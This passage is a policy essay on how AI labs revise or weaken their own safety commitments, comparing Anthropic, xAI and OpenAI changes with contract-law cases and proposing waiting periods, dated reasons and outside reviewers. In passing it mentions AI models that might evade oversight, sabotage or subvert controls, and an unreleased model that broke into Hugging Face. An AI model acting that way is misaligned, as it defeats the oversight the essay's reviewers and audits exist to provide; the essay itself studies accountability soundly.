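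OpenAI's fourth condition would stop this if the labs measured protection on a single agreed scale, since two labs can't each be more protective than the other. Instead, each lab picks the measure on which it does better. Each also treats the other's weakness as fixed, although both started with strong safeguards and could have kept them. By May, someone who needs a single dangerous answer can go to Alder, where an attack is five times as likely to get past the filter as in February, and someone who needs two days of help before anyone checks the account can go to Birch.

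The four tests would have stopped Alder in March. An evaluator running the same tests on both labs would have found Birch's slow reviews, but no fault in its filter. Slow reviews at Birch didn't make Alder's filter less useful, so loosening it wasn't necessary. With two weeks' notice, Birch might have hired more reviewers and removed Alder's excuse. Even if Alder had gone ahead, a 60-day limit would have required it to prove its case again in May. Under a rule based on the prevention doctrine, Birch couldn't have cited Alder's weaker filter, because Birch had set off the exchange by breaking its own promise.

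A third developer could give Alder a better excuse by publishing an equally capable model with no filters for anyone to download. Nobody could recall the copies, so the change would be lasting and easy to prove. Alder would still have to show why it needed a weaker filter. If its only reason was that customers preferred one, it would have shown that its promise was now expensive to keep without showing that keeping it no longer served a purpose.

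## Changing the commitment after it is made

A lab that can't meet the conditions of an escape clause can rewrite the commitment instead. It can do this even when no rival has been careless and there is no emergency, and the old commitment doesn't return when circumstances improve. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company has published all nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and usually explains what it changed.

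### Looser tests and a wider exception

The first big revision took effect in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to make an affirmative case. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped the 1% figure for how much computing power its testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. After the revision, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger only more testing and faster preparation, rather than the stronger safeguards required by the first policy.

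Anthropic added some duties in the same revision, including a threshold for models that speed up AI research and written reports for the people who approve launches. It had used the first version for a year and found parts of it unworkable, so most of these changes are easy to defend.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened the policy's escape clause, a change that got less attention. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic left the wider exception out of its list of the revision's most notable changes, although the exception could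 weaken any safeguard a threshold required.

A smaller revision in March 2025 was also easy to miss. Anthropic dropped its original promise to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below, and said so in the change log at the back of the policy. But in the summary on its website, it mentioned only the replacement commitment, which was to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete then added that a redline linked from the website, a copy marking every insertion and deletion, did discuss the change.

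### Eight days before the first use

Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. A footnote determined how far the standard covered theft by Anthropic's own staff. In March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

On 14 May, Anthropic changed the footnote. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) limits the promise to "basic insider risk", which comes from people with no access to the systems that process model weights. The standard no longer applies to anyone who has that access or can request it for a limited time, including a newly hired engineer who can ask for an hour. The policy classes these people as "sophisticated" risks because of their permissions, though the word normally describes skill.

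Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3. Greenblatt (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025) welcomed the new protections but accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so it could meet its own requirements.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Its main worry at this level was that many people would get an unguarded model to help them make weapons, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everybody an unguarded model. The case for the change therefore depends on how many employees could steal the weights, and Anthropic gave no number.

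The old footnote did need clarifying. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works on the policy at Anthropic, describes confusion inside the company. Some people believed the standard should stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind. But Anthropic resolved the confusion in its own favour a week before the launch.

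Anthropic was probably required to apply the ASL-3 standard, although *Activating ASL3 protections* presents this as a precaution the company chose to take. Under its policy at the time, if Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic activated the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

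Under Anthropic's policy, if the company fell short of the standard in the old footnote, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it had to delete the weights. Changing the footnote was much easier than either. Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway, but outsiders can't tell, because the company never had to show it.

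### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed the company "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.2 still promised to pause training if a model outgrew the company's security. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

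Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, its highest safety levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

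Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason from his own experience at the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell short. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but his account still suggests that the burden of keeping a promise can become great enough to distort the judgement about whether it applies.

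The critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the pledge to prove it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks Anthropic was right to drop the pledge but should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, though he credits the company for announcing the change openly instead of making it quietly just before a release.

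In the company's defence, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He had expected the first version to change a lot. Hubinger says he was only describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. But Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

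The escape clause had always made Anthropic's pledge conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund note, so it isn't quite right to say, as critics sometimes do, that an unconditional promise became a conditional one. The rewrite changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if a rival behaved badly. It now begins with weaker ones and promises more only if its rivals behave well or it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds that the old exception applied only once somebody else had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now reach one first.

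By its own account, Anthropic was not yet facing the emergency described in its old escape clause. It changed the commitment instead of waiting to invoke the clause.

The rewrite also removed the threshold that Anthropic seemed closest to crossing. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder. If a model could do that work, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the duty to explain into a recommendation for the industry. The old duty would have become awkward for Anthropic very soon, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year and Anthropic had just published a report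 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's training delay in November was no substitute for the pledge, whose supporters wanted a pause until the safeguards were ready.

### Revisions at other labs

Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, released in August, had no such thresholds. xAI hadn't promised to keep the draft's terms, and it may have had technical reasons for dropping the thresholds. But without a change log and an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting its framework or weakening it.

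OpenAI took a better approach in August 2026, at least in the order of its steps. It announced the rewrite of its framework 11 days after its first warning about Astra's cyber capabilities, then assessed Astra under the old text, which it had written before it knew the results. Axios reported that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and had paused many Astra and cyber-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. The next test will be whether the new framework keeps the duty to halt development at the Critical level.

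### When the other side can change the terms

Employers and websites often reserve the right to change their terms, so courts have had to decide when such a power goes too far.

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a California telephone company, promised its managers that it would retrain them and find them other jobs if it eliminated theirs. It said it would keep this policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Former managers sued, and in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) California's Supreme Court considered whether the company could end the policy even though no such material change had occurred.

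The court ruled for Pacific Bell by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have earned. The majority didn't consider the original promise illusory, because Pacific Bell had to honour it while the policy was in force. The dissenters thought a company that promises to keep a policy until something happens should do so.

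Anthropic's February rewrite closely resembles this case. Like Pacific Bell, Anthropic had named the circumstances in which it might do less, then withdrew the promise before they arose. The pledge had lasted 29 months, which a court might well consider a reasonable time. But Pacific Bell gave nearly six months' notice, while Anthropic announced its new policy on the day it took effect. It is also unclear who had earned anything under the pledge. Someone who joined the company because of it can resign, but can't get back the years they spent working there.

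Three cases under Texas law deal with retroactive changes. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), Halliburton told its employees that by staying in their jobs they would agree to arbitration, a private alternative to court, for disputes. Halliburton could amend or end the programme, so an employee argued that the company's own promise to arbitrate was illusory. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed, because Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about. It also had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme, and disputes that had already arisen would continue under the old rules.

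The video-rental chain Blockbuster had no such limits on its website terms, and could change any of them at any time with immediate effect. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued because the company had shared its customers' film choices on Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to move the case to arbitration. A federal judge refused because Blockbuster could have rewritten the arbitration clause after a dispute had begun, even though it hadn't tried to.

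In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court found a gym chain's promise to arbitrate illusory. The chain had to notify employees of changes to its handbook, but it could still apply a change to events that had already happened.

A lab that sees a worrying test result is in much the same position as Halliburton when it already knew about a dispute. If the lab can change its rules after seeing the result, the rules bind it only when it is willing to follow them anyway. A lab could adopt Halliburton's solution by promising that no amendment will apply to a model it has already begun to test. The lab in the invented commitment could then still change "a novice" to "a person with no scientific training", but not for the model its committee was about to discuss.

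The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has applied a similar idea to privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges of customers' children, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The Commission charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004, so no court tested the argument. It agreed not to apply such changes to old information unless customers opted in, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

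Gateway could ask each customer for consent, which a lab can't do with the public. The nearest equivalent would be for the lab to apply a weaker rule only to models it starts training after the change.

### Six limits on the power to amend

California's SB 53 sets a minimum. A large developer that makes a material change to the framework it publishes under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab could therefore change its framework and launch a model weeks before explaining the change. The law doesn't define "material" or require anyone to approve the justification. It also may not cover changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

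A lab can set stricter limits for itself. The table compares six of them, using a waiting period of 60 days as an example.

| Limit on amendments | Insider footnote, May 2025 | Pause pledge, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Anthropic had one, and called the change minor | Anthropic had one, but it only pointed to a separate post |
| Redline | Anthropic provided one | Anthropic's version history lists none for the rewrite |
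| Stated reasons | Anthropic gave some, but not the number of employees it was excluding | Anthropic gave detailed ones for the main change |
| Waiting period | Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old footnote or wait until 13 July | The pledge would have stayed in force until 25 April |
| Outside consent | A reviewer could have asked for the number of employees and whether Anthropic met the old standard | A reviewer could have asked for something in return |
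| No weakening near a trigger | The change would have had to wait until after the launch | Anthropic would have had to keep the research threshold it was struggling to rule out |

The requirements in the first three rows are useful, and Anthropic already does much of what they require. In July 2026, for example, it stopped promising to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the material was highly sensitive, so readers can judge its reasons. By contrast, Williams and Freund found no explanation in the February rewrite for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. But explaining a change, however well, doesn't prevent it.

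A waiting period has more effect, because the lab must keep following the old rule for a while. If Anthropic already complied with the old footnote in May 2025, it could have launched Claude Opus 4 on time; if not, it would have had to use its temporary measures or delay the launch. Either way, outsiders would have learned whether the company needed the change. A waiting period could also delay improvements, but a lab can avoid this, and any argument about which changes count as improvements, by complying with both the old and new versions until the period ends.

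Requiring an outsider's consent to changes comes closest to ordinary contract law, in which one side usually can't drop a promise unless the other agrees. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't need the Trust's agreement. A reviewer with a veto might well have accepted the February rewrite, as Williams and Freund did on balance, but in exchange for other commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. However, a stubborn or badly informed reviewer could force the lab to keep a rule that doesn't work.

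The ban on weakening a rule near its trigger is the strongest of the six, but the lab has to define "near". The ban could start when the lab says it may be approaching a threshold, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, and acknowledged that its next models might need ASL-3. Its statement of 10 February would have started the ban for the research threshold in the same way. But a lab would then have a reason not to make such statements, which is the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes. It would be safer to start the ban at an event the lab can't easily avoid, such as the first dangerous-capability test of a new model.

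A freeze could leave a lab stuck with a bad rule for the length of one launch. But like interpreting unclear wording against its author, it would encourage labs to fix problems early. Karnofsky gives a similar reason for not putting off the February rewrite. He thought a last-minute change would signal to other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient.

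These limits do little if the lab can amend them freely. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes "before any changes take effect". The current version requires publication only "prior to or on" the effective date. The difference may be no more than a day, but a lab could similarly cut a waiting period from 60 days to none just before changing something else. The waiting period therefore has to apply to changes in its own length too.

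## Reasons, records and outside reviewers

Waiting periods and freezes stop a lab from changing a rule after a bad test result, but the lab can still change the reasons it gives for a decision. A committee that cleared a model because the launch was close can later claim that it relied on the biological evidence. Unless someone wrote down the reasons at the time, a reviewer has only the committee's word.

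### Reasons with a date on them

In the invented example, the Safety Committee cleared its model on 12 March, after a pilot with twelve novices found no statistically significant difference. Suppose its members had recorded on 1 March, before anyone saw the results, that twelve people were too few to settle the question either way. On 12 March they would have had to set the pilot aside or contradict themselves in writing. A reviewer could show any contradiction from two short documents, without working out what anyone believed. Dated reasons can therefore help reviewers catch some of the self-deception that an honesty standard misses.

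Reasons written after the test but before the launch are weaker evidence than reasons written before the test, because the committee already knows which answer it wants. They still keep the committee from changing its story later. If it writes that it expects fewer than ten dangerous requests a month to get past the filter, and two hundred do, it can't claim that it expected two hundred. The record also protects an honest committee when a sensible decision turns out badly, because it shows the committee's reasons at the time.

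A lab that doesn't want to show anyone such a record straight away can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the text. When the lab later shows the record to a reviewer, the reviewer can recompute the hash and confirm that the lab hasn't altered the record. The lab could cheat by writing a record for each possible outcome, publishing a hash of each, and revealing only the convenient one, so it would have to number its hashes and account for all of them.

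### When explaining becomes a habit

Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have worked under a governance code that recommends, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. A company can depart from the code if it explains why to its shareholders, who judge the explanation. This arrangement is known as "comply or explain".

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no explanation for about one in six departures, and most of the explanations they did give mentioned no circumstance particular to the company. The researchers partly blamed shareholders, who did little to press for better explanations.

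*Applying the 'Comply-or-Explain' Principle* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2013) examined 715 departures by 257 British and German companies. Some companies disclosed a departure without giving a reason, and others gave reasons that had no substance. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the British code, was still publishing advice on how to write a proper explanation. It asked companies to give the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and how they were addressing them, and a date for returning to compliance.

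In a separate paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that followed it mechanically. Yet many shareholders didn't read the explanations closely, even though they had votes and money at stake. The public has less leverage over a lab, so a lab needs someone whose job is to question its reasons.

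An outside reviewer can start by asking whether the lab's explanation of its decision could appear unchanged in the report on the next model. "We considered the pilot and found that the help was not significant" would fit almost any model. A critic can argue with an explanation that fits only one model, such as "Three of six novices with the model succeeded, against one of six without it, and we treat this as uninformative because chance alone would often produce such a gap."

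### What Anthropic has to write down

Anthropic's policy contains a version of comply or explain. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching standards. It must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report.

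The staff who draft the report collect internal criticism of its methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Internal criticism can therefore reach people above the two who decide, though normally only after they have decided.

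The August 2026 report contained at least one embarrassing admission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its blocking filters that had lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company was revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. Anthropic's duty to report departures probably did cover the filter gap. But that duty is of little use until somebody notices the lapse, and the February report came out while the filters were still off.

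The policy gives employees several ways to raise concerns. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who complained and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "may" tell the public but doesn't have to.

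About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and had the right approvals without considering whether its conclusions were correct. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result.

### Two findings before a review is compulsory

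Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report's substance only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each make the second finding alone. The first finding depends on Anthropic concluding that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and its November determination left unclear which models, if any, cross it. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate AI research, would not be "highly capable" in this sense, so Anthropic could redact most of its report on that model without having to obtain an outside review.

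The Trust can fill much of this gap. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, whether or not anyone has made the two findings, and it must approve the reviewer. However, the review can be "public or private", and the policy doesn't specify who decides. A private review would inform the Trust but not the public. The Trust also relies on briefings from Anthropic, the company it oversees, to learn what deserves a review.

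Once a full review begins, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret, but they can criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

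### What the published reviews found

Anthropic has invited more review than this minimum requires. In 2025, METR commented on a pilot report, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted version (METR, 2026). It has since reviewed the sections on automated research in the February and August Risk Reports.

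The review of the February report shows how a careful reader can find weaknesses in a lab's evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

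Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. But checking only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. If three people had misread the question and answered too high, and three others too low, Anthropic would have found only the first three. The invented committee made a similar mistake when it didn't question a pilot that produced the result it wanted.

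METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, yet agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A reviewer limited to the lab's own evidence would probably have had to disagree or ask for much more evidence. METR also prepared a second version of its review without the objection about the unanswered question, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

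The review had two weaknesses as a check. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but didn't use that right or redact anything. The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

METR had better access for the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the METR team it was hosting.

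That access revealed a difference between the two versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of the difference 83 days after Anthropic published the report and five days before the company declared its threshold met.

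### Safety cases and guests at OpenAI

OpenAI is trying to record its reasons earlier, through safety cases. In one, staff might set out their evidence that training didn't teach a model to evade oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that structured documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* in November describes a process in which a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is more timely than a report every few months, because each decision has its own written case. But OpenAI still treats full safety cases as something to work towards, and a case helps outsiders only if at least one of them can read it.

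On 16 November OpenAI announced four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of Transluce's six-week visit. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether they get any access beyond what the two sides have agreed. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

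Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But the complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of their work. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will test specific claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove that claim, whereas "our safeguards are adequate" is much harder to refute.

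OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it causes a problem when an engineer admits that her team rushed a filter and there is no written record of it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what she said, Apollo can report the refusal but not the admission.

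### Auditors and board committees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, would extend outside checks to more companies. Deutscher (2026) describes its four recommendations in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. A company should build strong internal controls, assign a dedicated team to run them, appoint an external auditor to verify that they work, and form an independent board committee. The committee would oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

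President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document. The accord's most useful idea is to send the auditor's findings to people who don't run launches. But each company appoints its own auditor, and a board committee that learns of a problem may have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

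| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What may become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compulsory review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | Any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | The private Risk Report, internal data and staff | METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public evidence |
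| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Selected models, tests and safety cases | Findings on released models, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, after redactions and limits on what staff said |
| White House Accord | The company | The controls it has to verify | The auditor reports to a board committee |

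The lab has a hand in choosing the reviewer in every row. Only in the first does a separate body have to agree.

### A second opinion about the first

A hired adviser can make a doubtful decision harder to challenge. The conglomerate Loews controlled the general partner of Boardwalk, a partnership that owned natural gas pipelines. The general partner had an option to buy out the public investors at a price based on recent trading, but only if it received a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to materially reduce the rates it could charge customers. In 2018, after the federal energy regulator announced changes to how pipelines could recover taxes, the law firm Baker Botts gave that opinion. A second firm, Skadden, advised that accepting the opinion would be reasonable. Loews bought out the investors for about $1.5 billion.

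The investors, led by the fund Bandera, sued. In the 2021 trial ruling in *Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera*, Vice Chancellor Laster, who had decided *Akorn*, found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith. He thought the firm had worked backwards from the answer its client wanted and relied on unrealistic assumptions to reach it. He awarded the investors about $690 million.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in December 2022. The partnership agreement conclusively presumed that a general partner had acted in good faith if it relied on an expert's advice in a matter it reasonably believed to be within the expert's competence. The general partner had relied on Skadden, so it owed no damages, and the majority didn't need to decide whether Baker Botts had been honest. Laster ruled for the defendants on the remaining claims in September 2024, and the investors appealed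 again.

The protection in this case came from an unusually generous clause. Delaware ordinarily protects company directors who rely on an expert only if they do so in good faith and the expert was chosen with reasonable care. The general partner also benefited from the question it put to Skadden, which had to advise only on whether the general partner could reasonably accept Baker Botts's prediction of what would happen to Boardwalk's rates.

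### Choosing and instructing the reviewer

A lab could repeat this without anyone lying. Its committee could ask a consultancy whether it was reasonable to rely on the lab's internal tests, and the consultancy could say yes because the tests were competent and the staff were well qualified. Nobody outside the lab would have considered whether the model was dangerous. A lab should therefore ask the reviewer the same question its committee has to answer, and publish its instructions to the reviewer, including any assumptions it told the reviewer to make.

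The framework should also state that a favourable review doesn't prove the lab acted in good faith. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes close when it states that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". A reviewer's approval shouldn't cover work the reviewer never saw. For example, METR's reviews of the two 2026 Risk Reports dealt with automated research, but the gap in the filters appeared in the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons.

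How much a reviewer catches depends on who chooses the reviewer. Suppose five qualified reviewers would catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30% of a lab's self-serving calls, and the lab knows each one's rate. If the lab chooses alone, it can pick the one who catches 30%. In the earlier example of a hundred launches, an open standard with a reviewer that weak did worse than an outdated test. A reviewer drawn at random would catch 64% on average. If a body like the Trust could veto the lab's choice but recognised only the weakest reviewer as inadequate, the lab could still pick the one who catches 50%.

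In practice, reviewers are hard to rank, and many of them know each other because few people have the expertise. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic does not allow people to serve as external reviewers if they have a financial interest in the company or are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there, but this rule would still allow ordinary friendships.

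METR's criticism of the February report is evidence that it can be candid, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic didn't pay METR for the autumn assessment, apart from giving it free use of its models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is much larger and doesn't depend on one AI company for its survival. But it has a financial interest in AI's success, which can influence a reviewer as much as friendship can. It makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

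The objection about revocation is harder to answer. Amodei's original proposal compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A lab could at least appoint reviewers for a fixed term and let them publish their own account if it ended the term early. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. With reports due every quarter, readers would also easily notice if a reviewer stopped publishing.

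### Checking what can't be published

Labs have to keep some of the evidence behind their safety decisions secret, because publishing it would help attackers or let competitors build more capable models sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outsiders as a way for the company to be accountable for decisions whose evidence it can't publish.

Under this approach, the reviewer reads everything and publishes its conclusion, its confidence in that conclusion, and how far the conclusion depends on hidden evidence. In its assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

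The public still has to trust the reviewer's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion. A lab could give two reviewers the same access and have each write down its conclusion before seeing the other's. If the reviewers disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was less clear than either report suggested.

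Some redactions could also expire. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, but a forecast of next year's models is worth little to a competitor two years later. Anthropic already aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, so it could add a release date to those made for commercial reasons. Once the text was released, outsiders could check both the lab's judgement and the reviewer's.

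## Who can hold a lab to its words

An outside reviewer can publish evidence that a lab broke a commitment, but can't order the lab to keep it. A court can, if the case is brought by someone with standing, which is the right to sue over a particular wrong. Most of the people a broken commitment would harm don't have standing.

### Strangers to the contract

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties who made it. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company was told promptly but didn't provide enough pressure, and the fire spread to a nearby warehouse and destroyed it. The warehouse's owner sued and lost. Judge Cardozo held that the company had made its promise to the city and had not agreed to be liable to every resident whose property burned.

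Outsiders can enforce a contract if the parties intended to benefit them, as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy can. The warehouse's owner benefited from the hydrants only incidentally. If a lab put its safety framework into a contract with a government, the public would probably be in the same position as the owner, unless the contract said that injured people could sue.

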